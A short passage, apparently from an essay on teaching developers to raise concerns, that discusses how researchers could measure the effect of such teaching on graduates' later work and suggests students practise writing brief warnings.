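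To measure the effect on later work, researchers would have to follow graduates into their jobs and ask about specific events, such as the last time they raised a concern, whom they told and what changed. They would also need to compare graduates whose employers are similar, because a well-taught developer at a company that ignores warnings may achieve less than an untrained one at a company that listens. Lecturers can partly prepare students for unreceptive employers by having them practise writing a short warning that states what they found, how sure they are and what they want the reader to do.
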